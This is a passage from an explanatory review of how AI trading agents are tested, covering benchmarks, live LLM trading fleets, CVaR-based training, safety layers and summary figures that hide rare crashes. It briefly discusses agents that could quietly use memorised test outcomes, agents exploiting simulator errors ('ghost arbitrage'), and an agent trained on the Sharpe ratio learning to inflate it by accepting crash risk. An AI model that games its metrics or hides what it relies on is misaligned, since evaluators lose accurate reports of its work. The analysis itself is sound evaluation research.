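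Switching strategies based on recent profits can also backfire. One GPT-5.4 agent built a selector that tracked the returns of four betting rules and used whichever was ahead. The agent lost 32.9%, the worst result of the model's five runs. One run can't show that the selector caused the loss, but a rule that leads after a few dozen bets may be ahead by luck.

It is unclear how much better an agent could have done with the same data. A person who had built football models for two years spent a week on the task and earned 5.1% from 39 bets, though the strategy had a 38% chance of losing money by that person's own forecasts. When Grady and colleagues gave Opus a list of expert criteria for a sophisticated strategy, it met more of them and lost an average of 0.7% over three runs. So the agents probably lost money partly because they didn't know good methods, though they didn't follow all the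 advice when they had it.

Contamination affects this test too, because the models' training data extends past the end of the season. One GPT-5.4 agent wrote that it knew Burnley had lost 0–3 to Manchester City, but followed its forecasting program instead. Grady and colleagues had told the agents to bet by explicit rules and threatened to disqualify those that didn't. It would be harder to detect an agent that remembered the season's high scoring, 3.28 goals per match against a historical average of 2.67, and lowered its estimates for draws without saying why. The researchers saw no sign of this, and the agents' poor results make it unlikely that they used such knowledge well.

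### A profitable average with two bankruptcies

KellyBench may not have offered agents a good approach to find. In one part of *AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), agents run a simulated vending machine for a year, and some clearly did find a good approach. Each agent orders stock, sets prices and collects cash, and it goes bankrupt if its losses reach 500 dollars.

In the version without unexpected incidents, the model Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro finished with an average profit of 495 dollars over five runs. Two runs went bankrupt, so the other three must have averaged about 1,160 dollars. Even those three were slow to recover, and the average balance over the whole year was a loss of 10 dollars.

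All five agents began by repeatedly buying or trying to load products that did not fit the machine's small slots, which tied up cash in stock they couldn't sell. Three eventually switched to products that fitted, while the other two ran out of money. The same model, with the same instructions, could either correct the mistake or persist until it went bankrupt. This is more worrying than a trader missing a change of regime, because a product that doesn't fit gives much clearer feedback than a losing trade.

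Kimi K2.6 had the opposite problem. It found a profitable routine early but did not keep it up, waiting more and restocking less. Its earnings fell from $5.89 a day in the first three months to $2.86 in the last three, while GPT-5.4's rose from $5.69 to $7.67. The equivalent in trading would be staying out of the market while the strategy still works.

The design may have contributed to both failures. At each decision, the agent saw the current state of the business and summaries of at most eight recent steps. It had no long-term notes, so it could easily forget a lesson or lose track of a routine. The results are weaker evidence about agents that can keep a full record.

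### Two fleets trading at live prices

Testing in live markets avoids contamination, because models can't have trained on future prices. In Alpha Arena, a public contest run by nof1, six models each traded $10,000 of real money on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid. The contest publishes profits and losses but not detailed records of how each agent's settings and instructions shaped its trades, so its results can't show whether an agent noticed that its approach had stopped working.

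Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two other fleets of agents in much more detail in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. The researchers work for the DX Research Group, which operated both fleets, and outsiders can see only summaries of the second fleet's raw data. Still, the paper doesn't seem promotional, because it reports that neither fleet had an edge in predicting prices and that the researchers had retracted three earlier findings.

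The first fleet traded *memecoins*, cryptocurrencies with no business behind them, for 21 days in February and March 2026. Users put real money into 3,505 accounts, and 16.2% of these finished with a profit. Each trade cost 2.3%, or about 4.6% to buy and sell a coin once, so a strategy needed unusually large gains just to cover its costs.

The second fleet ran from June to August 2026, with around 100 agents active at a time. Users set each agent's risk level and trading frequency, and could add instructions in their own words. The agents traded *perpetual futures*, contracts that track an asset's price and allow heavy borrowing. Most accounts used simulated money at live prices. The simulation left out some real costs and closed failing positions later than the exchange would have, so it probably understated the losses.

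Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions by how volatile the asset had been in the 24 hours before the agent bought or sold it.

| Positions, from calmest to wildest | Hourly volatility | Median leverage | Share liquidated | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sixth | 0.31% | 5 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| Second | 0.49% | 5 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| Third | 0.70% | 5 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| Fourth | 0.94% | 5 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
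| Fifth | 1.22% | 5 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| Last sixth | 1.75% | 5 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

With leverage of 5, an agent deposits $1,000 to control a position worth $5,000. If the price moves about 20% against it, the deposit is lost and the exchange closes the position, which traders call *liquidation*. If hourly moves are independent, a 20% move within a day is about 13 standard deviations for the least volatile assets but only 2.3 for the most volatile. The agents used the same leverage for both, and their positions tended to be larger in the more volatile assets. They made no volatility adjustment like the one that improved the momentum strategy described earlier.

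The agents' owners are partly responsible for this. The risk setting affected leverage more than any market condition did, and when users specified a leverage in their instructions, the agents largely followed it. An agent following a fixed setting may have recognised that the market was dangerous but not treated that as a reason to trade less.

Writing down the liquidation risk didn't make agents trade more safely. The prompts called for agents to calculate how far the price could move before liquidation, and they did so in 45% of entries, but chose the same position sizes as in other entries. Exchanges liquidated 5.8% of the positions with the calculation, against 1.2% of the rest. Barton and colleagues suspect that agents mention the distance mainly when they are already planning an aggressive trade. If so, the calculation didn't cause the extra liquidations.

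Only 205 of the 6,400 positions ended in liquidation, but they accounted for 74% of gross losses. Of these, 128 came from agents that followed momentum and had the highest setting for trading frequency, though these agents held only about 11% of all positions. Roughly 18% of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4% of the others. None of the 411 momentum positions at lower frequency settings ended in liquidation.

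A user could therefore have identified most of the danger from the settings before the agent placed an order. Frequent trading may not have caused the liquidations, since users who chose the highest frequency may also have written riskier instructions. The pattern still suggests checking particular combinations of strategy and settings for severe losses, which the fleet-wide liquidation rate of 3.2% doesn't show.

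The fleet came closest to misapplying a strategy when it bought assets that had just risen. The agents entered positions after sharp one-hour moves about 2.5 times as often as they would have by chance. Prices had moved 1.37% in the direction of the trade over the four hours before entry, then moved 0.07% against it over the next four, which is indistinguishable from zero. Short-term moves on the exchange tended to reverse slightly on 36 of 47 days. So the agents followed momentum in a market that gave it little support, and apparently kept doing so. But Barton and colleagues found no group of agents whose profits were reliably above zero, so the strategy may never have been profitable for them.

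The agents' entries were no better than random by one measure. The price moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within a day in 43.2% of positions, and a price moving at random with the volatilities in the table would do so in about 42% of cases. Almost half of the positions that reached this gain closed at a loss, but that does not show that the agents exited badly, because nobody could have known at the time which gains would last.

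Fixed exits would have reduced the losses even if the agent never noticed that its strategy had stopped working. Barton and colleagues recalculated each trade as if it had closed automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The average result improved by 0.39 percentage points, and about 60% of this came from avoiding the large losses on liquidated positions. The trades still lost money on average.

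Some agents also failed to notice that their instructions had changed. One opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that was no longer in its instructions, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later. Agents that wrote to their memory more often tended to earn less, although losing agents may have had more to write about.

A stronger model might do better, but the fleet's records offer little support for that so far. In June 2026, Barton and colleagues gave three models the same 416 recorded trading situations. Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic, chose no better than two cheaper Qwen models, though it was more consistent. When the researchers repeated a situation and required a trade, Fable changed its choice in 35% of cases and the Qwen models in 90–95%. The models made one decision per situation, each from a fixed record, so the comparison can't show whether any of them would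 change its approach after a series of losses.

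## Does training against severe losses teach an agent when to stop?

A developer whose agent loses heavily in a few episodes can give those episodes more weight in training, add a rule that cuts positions in dangerous markets, or impose limits that apply regardless of what the agent has learned. Any of these can reduce the worst losses. Halving every position can also reduce them, though, and that requires no knowledge of when the strategy works.

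To test whether an agent has learned when to use its strategy, a tester can compare it with a fixed policy that has the same average market exposure. An agent that has learned this should lose less than the fixed policy in bad markets or earn more in good ones. If the system also contains a hand-written rule or an outside limit, the tester has to run it with and without the learned part. Only one of the studies below, on an options market maker, compared its agent with a matched fixed policy. A constant shift in position could explain about half of that agent's improvement. The other half is better evidence that the agent learned when to use its strategy, although it comes from only one period of market history.

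### What CVaR rewards

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average outcome in the worst fraction of episodes, such as the worst 5%. Training an agent to improve this average seems like a direct way to reduce rare heavy losses. The table shows what this training would reward in the illustration, where the imperfect gate avoids 60% of bad episodes and skips 10% of good ones.

| Policy in the illustration | Average of all episodes | Average of the worst 5% | Average of the worst 10% |
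|---|---|---|---|
| Always trade | 0.15% | −35% | −16.5% |
| Always trade at half size | 0.075% | −17.5% | −8.25% |
| Imperfect gate | 1.01% | −14% | −7% |
| Perfect gate | 1.9% | 0% | 1% |
| Never trade | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Averaged over the worst 5% of episodes, a perfect gate ties with never trading, and the imperfect gate does worse. Training an agent only on this measure therefore does not reward it for continuing to use its strategy. Widening the tail puts the imperfect gate ahead of never trading only when the average covers about the worst half of all episodes.

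A developer can instead maximise the overall average plus λ times the average of the worst 5%. The imperfect gate then scores 1.01% − 14% × λ, which is negative once λ exceeds about 0.07. A slightly larger λ would teach the agent to abandon the gate, even though the gate earns far more than trading all the time.

To train on CVaR, Zhang (2025), in *Tail-Safe Hedging*, uses a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev. Let *L* be the loss in an episode, with gains counted as negative losses, and let *q* be the tail fraction. Then

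CVaR = min over *t* of { *t* + E[max(0, *L* − *t*)] / *q* }.

Here *t* is a threshold, and only losses above it enter the expectation. In the illustration with *q* = 10%, the best threshold is −2%, the loss in a good episode. Losses in bad episodes exceed it by 37 percentage points, so the formula gives −2 + (0.05 × 37)/0.10 = 16.5%, which matches the table. The formula is useful because an algorithm can adjust the threshold and the policy together by gradient descent, without first working out which episodes are in the tail.

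### Learning only from the worst episodes

With the threshold held at its best value, the gradient is

∇CVaR = E[max(0, *L* − *t*) × ∇log *P*] / *q*,

where *P* is the probability that the policy gives to the agent's actions in that episode. The algorithm lowers CVaR by making the actions in the worst episodes less likely, in proportion to how far each loss exceeds the threshold. Every other episode has a weight of zero. In 1,000 episodes of the illustration, the agent learns from the 50 bad ones and discards the other 950.

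This wastes data and keeps the agent from learning good strategies. If the agent finds a way to earn 3% instead of 2% in good episodes, its policy doesn't change, because those episodes stay outside the tail. If it reads bad news, stops buying and avoids a crash, that episode also falls outside the tail, so the agent learns only from the crashes in which it kept buying.

The agent can still learn a gate from those crashes if its observations distinguish them from good episodes. If bad news precedes every crash, the gradient reduces buying after bad news. If good and bad episodes look alike, the gradient reduces buying everywhere, because the good episodes have no weight and can't offset the bad ones. Training on CVaR therefore closes the gate in this situation, whereas ordinary training on the average opened it fully.

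Later methods reduce the waste. Zhang starts with a wide tail, such as the worst 10%, and narrows it towards 2.5% as training proceeds. Zhang's agent also learns the whole distribution of returns, so ordinary episodes help it estimate the tail. A controller then samples the tail more often. These changes make the estimate steadier, but they don't add new kinds of crash to the training data.

### Two policies that separate in extreme markets

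Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, extrapolate from moderately large losses to the largest ones. They pick a threshold *u* below the target tail and fit a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the amounts by which losses exceed it. The curve has a scale σ and a shape ξ, which sets how quickly larger losses become rarer. The estimate is

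CVaR ≈ *u* + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (*s*^ξ − 1)/ξ],

where *s* is the share of losses above *u* divided by the target tail fraction. Their target was the worst 0.1%, which is only 50 of 50,000 simulated price paths. If 5% of losses exceed *u*, then *s* is 50 and the agent can learn from 2,500 paths. The extrapolation assumes that moderate losses indicate how bad the extreme ones will be. It would fail in the illustration, which has no losses between zero and 35%.

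Pérez Mendoza and Godin tested the method on *hedging*, holding one asset to offset the risk of another. The agent has sold a call option that lets its buyer purchase a share for 140 after 63 trading days. The share starts at 100, so the option usually expires worthless. But with the simulator's settings, in about 2.5% of episodes the price jumps, typically by about 50%, and the agent owes a large payment. The agent can protect itself by holding shares, so placing no orders is the risky choice here. The equivalent of trading less everywhere is always holding a fixed number of extra shares.

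One policy trained on the ordinary CVaR estimate and another on the fitted curve, with the same network and price paths. Both had a position limit to stop them from doubling their bets after losses. The table shows their hedging errors (positive means a loss) on 100,000 ordinary paths and on 3,000 paths where the option's payoff was in the top 0.1%.

| Hedging error | Ordinary paths, ordinary estimate | Ordinary paths, fitted curve | Extreme paths, ordinary estimate | Extreme paths, fitted curve |
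|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Median | −0.63 | −0.40 | 16.52 | 9.13 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The mean on the ordinary test couldn't have revealed the difference, because extreme paths make up only 0.1% of the market, and a gap of 7.46 on those paths changes the overall mean by less than 0.01. The gap appeared at each of four training sizes between 50,000 and 400,000 paths, so it probably wasn't due to chance in one training run.

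Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that the second test selects extreme paths, so its results don't imply an equal reduction in risk across the whole market. Another of their comparisons supports this. Over four training runs, the two methods reached about the same CVaR on validation data, the quantity both tried to minimise. The fitted-curve policy may therefore lose less when the option's payoff is extreme but more in other bad episodes.

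Neither policy could have learned to recognise an approaching jump, because the simulator makes jumps equally likely at every moment and the agent sees only the price, the time left and its own position. The agent can learn how much protection to hold at a given price and date, and how to react after a jump. The reported tests compare errors, so they do not show whether the better policy adapts its holdings or holds more shares throughout. A tester could check this by adding a fixed number of shares to the weaker policy and seeing whether its errors fall to the level of the better policy's.

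### The market maker

An options market maker trades options with clients and hedges the resulting positions, usually by *delta hedging*. A portfolio's delta is the change in its value when the underlying index moves by one point. A delta hedger trades the index each day to bring the delta to zero.

In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to choose how much of the delta to hedge. Its only inputs were the index level and the delta of its clients' options. They trained it on data from 1996 to 2017 to improve its worst 5% of outcomes, then tested it on 40-day episodes from January 2018 to August 2023.

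The agent averaged −77.7 in its worst 5% of episodes, compared with −80.2 for delta hedging, so its tail loss was 3.1% smaller. It also gave up an average of 0.65 per episode. Its tail loss was 8.9% smaller in volatile falling markets but 9.9% larger in volatile rising ones. The agent tended to leave its *net delta*, the part it did not hedge, below zero, so it gained when the index fell and lost when the index rose.

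A constant bet against the index would produce the same pattern without any learned conditions, so Chen and colleagues compared the agent with a fixed bet that had the same average net delta. The agent outperformed delta hedging by 2.5 points and the fixed bet by 1.2 points. It also traded about 3% fewer shares, but this saved only 0.16 per episode, so trading less doesn't explain the improvement.

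The agent hedged least when its clients' options had a negative delta and the index had already fallen during the episode. It varied its position with the market, but it was reacting to a fall that had begun, which is a weaker ability than predicting one. During the crash of 2020, its net delta was negative for the first half of the decline and turned positive about a week before the bottom, because the clients' options had changed. In the slower decline of 2022, its net delta stayed negative throughout.

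Whether the agent learned to vary its position depended on the training data. Chen and colleagues trained it with the same objective in several other markets and tested each version on real market history from 2018 to 2023.

| Training market | Net delta in volatile rising markets | Net delta in volatile falling markets | Tail loss compared with delta hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical index and option prices | −3.5 | −7.1 | 3.3% smaller |
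| Historical index, option values from a formula | −2.6 | −2.6 | 1.9% smaller |
| Simulated index with changing volatility | −3.3 | −4.9 | 1.1% smaller |
| Simulated index with constant volatility | +0.4 | +0.4 | 1.0% larger |

These figures are averages over three training runs, so the first row differs slightly from the results above. The agent trained with constant volatility learned something close to ordinary delta hedging. The one trained on the historical index with formula-based option values learned an almost constant bet against the market. The agent trained with changing volatility varied its bet, but did no better than a fixed bet of the same average size. Only the agent trained on real prices for both the index and the options learned adjustments that clearly helped. All four agents were trained on CVaR, so that objective alone was not enough to teach an agent when to protect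 itself.

All of this evidence comes from one market history. The 40-day windows from the 1,386 starting dates overlap heavily and amount to only about 35 separate windows, so the worst 5% is fewer than two. When Chen and colleagues resampled the history in 63-day blocks to allow for this overlap, the interval for the overall improvement was −2.1 to +8.1 points, which includes zero. Their interval for the 1.2-point advantage over the fixed bet was narrower, from 0.6 to 1.9, but they calculated it by grouping episodes by start date, which treats neighbouring windows as more independent than they are.

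### PPO-HRAP and its hand-written gate

A developer can also write the gate by hand and let the agent learn the rest. Duong and Huynh (2026) did this in *PPO-HRAP* for an agent that splits its account each day between cash and SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The agent learns by Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that did well in Hudson River Trading's simulator.

The rule first checks the trend. If the fund's 20-day return is positive and its 5-day average price is above its 20-day average, the market counts as rising. If both are negative, it counts as falling. The rule then checks for stress using the VIX, an index of expected volatility. A VIX of 0.8 standard deviations above its average over the past year counts as stress, and 1.8 or more counts as a crisis. Each combination has a target position *w\**. The system then mixes this target with the agent's chosen position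 *a*:

*w* = (1 − ρ) × *a* + ρ × *w\**.

Duong and Huynh set ρ to 0.6, so the rule has more influence than the agent. The reward also penalises drawdown, turnover and moving away from the target, and the drawdown penalty is heavier when the VIX is high.

In the test from 2020 to 2022, the system returned 27.6% and had a maximum drawdown of 18.5%. Holding the fund throughout returned 17.6% with a drawdown of 34.1%. The system held an average of 43% in the fund when the VIX was high and 88% when it was low.

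The system did more than trade less everywhere. A passive account with 54% in the fund would have had about the same drawdown but returned only about 10%. However, the system's exposure could fall in this way even if the agent had learned nothing about stress. The table shows the positions the system would take if the agent always asked to invest everything.

| Market | Rule's target | Position if the agent always asks for 100% |
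|---|---|---|
| Rising, calm | 100% | 100% |
| Rising, stressed | 50% | 70% |
| Mixed | 30% | 58% |
| Weakly falling | 10% | 46% |
| Falling, calm | 0% | 40% |
| Falling, stressed | −10% | 34% |
| Falling, crisis | −80% | −8% |

Such an agent is plausible. When Duong and Huynh trained PPO on profit alone, it got exactly the same results in the main test as holding the fund.

The full system could be compared with one version that replaces the learned action with a constant 100%, and another that runs the rule alone by setting ρ to 1. If either did as well as the full system, the learned part would have added little. Duong and Huynh's ablation includes neither comparison, so it can't settle how much the learned part adds. It only varies ρ between 0.3 and 0.7, using validation data from 2018 and 2019. As ρ rose, the maximum drawdown fell from 18.9% to 16.5%, while the return stayed between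 6.9% and 8.0%. This suggests that much of the protection comes from the rule.

Soft Actor-Critic's results from repeated training conflict with its result in the main test, which complicates the comparison with PPO-HRAP. Over five runs, Soft Actor-Critic had an average maximum drawdown of 4.7%, against 18.8% for PPO-HRAP, and an average return of 19.8%, against 27.3%. These figures would mean that an agent trained only on profit, with no regime rule or drawdown penalty, controlled its losses better. But the five runs supposedly include the random seed of the main test, where Soft Actor-Critic had a drawdown of 34.1%. That run alone would raise the five-run average to at least 6.8%, so the two sets of figures can't describe the same setup. PPO-HRAP's results agree across the two sets.

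A hand-written gate can act sooner than one that waits for a decline in the strategy's profits, which can take years to show. But its usefulness depends on its indicator. In the illustration, one company loses the business that made its shares valuable, which might not move the VIX. Duong and Huynh also wrote their rule after the test period, when the market's behaviour in the 2020 crash was well known.

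### Penalties in a flawed simulator

Adding a penalty to the reward may not produce even simple caution. *Law-Strength Frontiers and a No-Free-Lunch Result for Law-Seeking Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2025) tests this in a simulated options market whose prices obey no-arbitrage laws, which prevent traders from locking in a profit without risk. Zhang trained a neural network to imitate this market, then trained the trading agents inside that network.

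The network's predictions sometimes broke the laws, which created profits that didn't exist in the original market. Zhang calls these *ghost arbitrage* and separates the reward into a part that would remain in a market that obeyed the laws and a part that comes from the network's errors. Some agents received a penalty for violating the laws, which should have made the false profits less attractive.

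A baseline that never traded earned an average of 0.0191 per step. The agents that Zhang trained with the penalty or selected by it earned nothing or lost money. Zhang also measured how much law violations worsened when a shock hit the market. On this measure, the baseline scored about zero and the agents typically scored 1.6 or more.

The penalties were for breaking pricing laws, so the experiment doesn't directly test training against severe losses. It does give reason for caution about reward penalties, because every agent would have done better on both measures by placing no orders, as the baseline did, yet the agents didn't learn even to trade less everywhere. Testing whether they could learn when to trade would require a market where trading makes money before the shock and loses money after it, and a comparison of their positions in the two periods. Comparing the agents with a baseline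 that never trades doesn't test this.

Zhang concludes that penalties alone are too weak and recommends building the laws into the system as hard constraints.

### Limits outside the policy

In the illustration, a fixed limit of three lots would hold the loss in a bad episode to the 13% calculated earlier and leave the good episodes unchanged. The average score would rise to 1.25%, better than the imperfect gate's 1.01%.

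The limit works so well because the agent never needs a fourth lot in the illustration's good episodes. If some prices fell below 88 before recovering, the limit would also reduce profit. The agent has learned nothing from the limit, and without it would still buy all the way down to 40.

Tail-Safe, the system from Zhang's hedging paper, has a more elaborate version of such a limit. A learned policy proposes a trade, and a *safety layer* replaces it with the closest trade that satisfies a set of constraints. These can include caps on borrowing, short selling, drawdown and the speed of trading. Let *u₀* be the proposed trade and *u* the one that the system executes. Leaving out trading costs, the layer minimises

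½(*u* − *u₀*)ᵀ*H*(*u* − *u₀*) + a large penalty for any *slack*,

where *H* sets how much each kind of change counts and slack is the amount by which a constraint has to give way.

For a limit such as maximum drawdown, let *h* be the distance between the account's current state and the limit. The layer requires that

*h*(next step) ≥ (1 − *c*) × *h*(now),

where *c* is between 0 and 1. With a drawdown limit of 20%, a current drawdown of 10% and *c* = 0.5, the next step may use up at most half of the remaining 10 points, so the predicted drawdown can't exceed 15%. The closer the account gets to the limit, the less further risk the agent may take.

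Zhang proves that the account stays within its limits if the layer finds a solution without slack, the amount by which a limit is relaxed, and the model's prediction errors stay below an assumed bound. A sudden price gap can push the errors above that bound. Zhang reports no violations of the hard limits when the layer found a solution without slack, but this is close to true by definition. All the tests used simulated markets, which Zhang says don't capture the jumps and structural breaks of real ones.

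A cap on how quickly trades may change prevents erratic trading, but it could also slow an agent that has correctly decided to close its whole position. Zhang's system tightens this cap in extreme volatility, when a quick exit may matter most.

In the tests, Tail-Safe had smaller losses in the worst 1–3% of outcomes than a baseline that used the safety layer alone, with similar results in ordinary episodes. When Zhang replaced the CVaR objective with the ordinary average, the agent still stayed within the limits but did not consistently match Tail-Safe in the worst outcomes. The learned part therefore seems to add some protection, but it is hard to judge how much because the ablation table gives only the direction of each change. The table also does not include a fixed policy with the same average exposure, which would show whether the agent adapts to danger or is cautious all the time.

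Training with the layer switched on may even give an agent less reason to learn when to stop. The layer corrects dangerous trades before they cause large losses, and in Tail-Safe an ordinary correction does not directly reduce the reward, which includes a penalty only when a constraint is relaxed or the calculation fails. Zhang reports that the constraint blocking trades that conflict with the system's signals became active more often during volatility spikes. The learned policy was apparently still proposing those trades when the market became dangerous.

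A tester could check this by saving each trade the policy proposes before the layer changes it. If the proposals become more cautious as the market grows dangerous, the agent has learned something about the conditions. If the proposals stay the same and the corrections grow, the protection comes from the layer. Zhang suggests tracking the size of the corrections for audits, but the reported results don't compare the agent's proposals in calm and dangerous markets.

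## Which summary figures reveal a few terrible episodes, and how many episodes do they need?

Several common summary figures would be the same for the agent in the illustration and for an agent that avoids every bad episode. Others would differ, but only if the test includes bad episodes, and a test of five episodes usually includes none.

### The same episodes in twelve figures

The table covers three policies in the illustration: always trading, the imperfect gate that avoids 60% of bad episodes and skips 10% of good ones, and a perfect gate. A skipped episode scores zero, and good and bad episodes occur in exactly the expected proportions.

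| Figure | Always trade | Imperfect gate | Perfect gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of profitable episodes | 95% | 85.5% | 95% |
| Median score | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Interquartile mean | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Interquartile range | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.15% | 1.01% | 1.9% |
| Standard deviation | 8.1% | 5.2% | 0.4% |
| Sharpe ratio per episode | 0.02 | 0.19 | 4.4 |
| Average of the worst 10% (CVaR) | −16.5% | −7% | 1% |
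| Average of the worst 5% (CVaR) | −35% | −14% | 0% |
| Worst episode | −35% | −35% | 0% |
| Maximum drawdown, averaged over episodes | 2.7% | 1.6% | 0.95% |
| Largest drawdown in any episode | 35% | 35% | 1% |

The *interquartile mean* is the average of the middle half of the scores, and the *interquartile range* is the width of that half. The Sharpe ratio here ignores interest on cash.

The top four rows don't distinguish always trading from a perfect gate. The share of profitable episodes doesn't reflect the size of gains and losses, and it ranks the imperfect gate last because a skipped episode earns nothing. The median depends only on the middle of the ranked scores. The interquartile mean leaves out the worst quarter of scores, so it would still be 2% if each bad episode wiped out the account.

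The mean includes every loss, but an agent that gained 0.15% in every episode would have the same mean as the agent that always trades. Adding the standard deviation isn't enough, because it treats gains and losses alike. An agent that loses 1.7% in 95 episodes and gains 35.3% in the other 5 has the same mean, standard deviation and Sharpe ratio as the agent that always trades, yet it never loses more than 1.7%.

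Conditional value at risk separates these two agents, but it averages the losses within the tail. Five losses of 35% give a worst-5% average of −35%, and so do one total loss and four losses of 18.75%. The worst episode would reveal the total loss, but it tends to be worse in longer tests. An agent that always trades has a 40% chance of losing 35% at least once in 10 episodes and a 99% chance in 100, so worst episodes are comparable only between tests of equal length.

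Drawdown depends on how the tester combines episodes. In the illustration, the account is down 1% when the price reaches 88 in a good episode, and down 35% in a bad one. The average across episodes is 2.7%, which looks harmless. If the account instead carries its money forward through 100 episodes, the maximum drawdown depends on their order. It is about 48% if one loss follows every 19 wins, and 88% if all five losses come in a row.

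### Why researchers trim the worst runs

The interquartile mean became popular in reinforcement learning because it helps researchers compare training algorithms using only a few runs of each. Training is expensive, so researchers typically train each algorithm only 3 to 10 times per task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied whether one algorithm would still beat another if researchers trained both again.

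Researchers trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from these runs to imitate the few runs reported in ordinary papers. The median score varied so much between samples that a dependable comparison would need about 50 to 100 runs. Published medians had put one algorithm, OTR, ahead of another, DER, although DER may be better.

The mean has a different weakness on Atari, where one game with very high scores can dominate the average. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1, but two algorithms scored above 50 on a single game. The interquartile mean limits the influence of such games by discarding the top and bottom quarters of the scores, and it needs fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement.

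In this procedure, each run's score is the average of 100 test episodes. If a tester trained many copies of the agent in the illustration and tested each on 100 episodes, most copies would go through several crashes, and the interquartile mean over copies would be about 0.2%, close to the true mean. It is 2% only when the tester computes it over single episodes, which Agarwal and colleagues did not design it for.

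Trimming can hide failures even when the figures summarize training runs rather than episodes. *SUN* (2026), a paper on exploration in reinforcement learning, describes a version of its method that collapsed in some runs on the two hardest mazes. On one measure, that version ranked second by interquartile mean but fifth by median. The method in *R2R2* (2026) beat the alternatives by more on the plain mean than on the interquartile mean, which the paper takes as a sign that the method mainly prevents disastrous runs. Such runs matter to a firm that trains one trading agent and deploys it, because that agent could come from one of them.

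Agarwal and colleagues also recommend a *performance profile*, a curve showing the share of runs that score above each possible value. If the curve were drawn for single episodes in the illustration, it would fall from 100% to 95% at a score of −35% and stay there until 2%. That small drop would be easy to overlook on a chart that compares several agents, but it shows the rare large losses that the median leaves out.

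### Measures designed for reliability

In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) proposed measuring ordinary variation and severe failure separately. They use the interquartile range for variation and CVaR for risk, and apply both in three settings: over time during training, across training runs, and across repeated episodes of a finished policy. In the last setting, the agent that always trades would have an interquartile range of zero and a CVaR (here, the average of the worst 5% of episodes) of −35%, so reporting only the interquartile range would make it look perfectly steady.

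They also borrow drawdown from finance, but use it to measure how far an agent's performance falls from its best level during training, not how much money the finished agent can lose. In their tests on simulated robots and 60 Atari games, the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) still uses their CVaR measure to assess finished policies.

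*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures of reliability for agents built on language models, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The researchers tested 15 models on general-assistant and customer-service tasks, running each task five times, and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose much more.

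Their consistency score is highest when an agent always succeeds or always fails at a given task. A trader that buys into the same crash in all five runs would get the highest score for that task. The score is useful because a trader whose orders change from run to run is hard to evaluate. But it can't reveal the problem in the illustration.

The predictability measures come closer to testing a gate. *Calibration* measures whether an agent that claims 80% confidence succeeds 80% of the time, and *discrimination* measures whether its confidence is higher before successes than before failures. If the agent in the illustration announced 95% confidence before every episode, it would be perfectly calibrated but show no discrimination. Among the 15 models, recent releases were noticeably better calibrated, but discrimination improved on the customer-service tasks and not on the general-assistant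 ones. Rabanser and colleagues asked for confidence after each task, but a trading test would need to record it before the agent places its orders.

Their safety score is

1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of a violation).

The paper leaves the product of probability and severity out of its overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities would hide rare disasters. I think this is right, but the product is already an average. A 5% chance of the worst severity, 1.0, gives the same score as a 20% chance of severity 0.25. In the illustration, the product is 5% × 35% = 1.75%, which is the loss term in the mean. The probability and severity are much more informative as separate numbers, which the paper also reports.

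### Raising a Sharpe ratio by accepting crashes

*Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) shows how a trader judged by the Sharpe ratio can raise it without any skill. Good years raise the standard deviation as well as the mean, so the trader can sell the chance of very good years and use the money to raise returns in ordinary ones. The trader can also sell put options, as Lo's Capital Decimation Partners did.

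In one example, a share index has an expected annual return of 15% and volatility of 15%, and the interest rate is 5%. Holding the index gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.631. Adding the best combination of one kind of call and one kind of put raises the ratio to 0.743, close to the theoretical maximum of 0.748. For each unit of the index, the trader sells 0.77 calls with a strike 12% above the current level and 2.58 puts with a strike 12% below it.

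With the options at standard Black-Scholes prices, this portfolio gains about 5% if the index ends the year unchanged. It loses about 38% if the index falls 20%, and about 75% if the index falls 30%. Under the model's bell-shaped distribution, a 20% fall happens less than once a century. The real S&P 500 fell that far in one of the 21 calendar years from 2004 to 2024, so the Sharpe ratio probably overstates how good the real trade is.

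Integral Investment Management, a hedge fund in Dallas, boasted in 1998 of the highest Sharpe ratio in its industry. Working from a newspaper account, Goetzmann and colleagues suggest that its record came partly from selling puts on share indices. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly 43 million dollars in the fund.

They also found that a manager with a losing record partway through a period can raise the Sharpe ratio for the whole period by borrowing heavily for the rest of it. An agent trained to maximize its Sharpe ratio could discover either method by trial and error, without intending to deceive anyone.

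The Sharpe ratio can also make a strategy look worse than it is. Goetzmann and colleagues built portfolios with perfect foresight about which companies would beat others in the same industry. These portfolios never had a losing year, but the combined one had a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26 because its gains varied from year to year.

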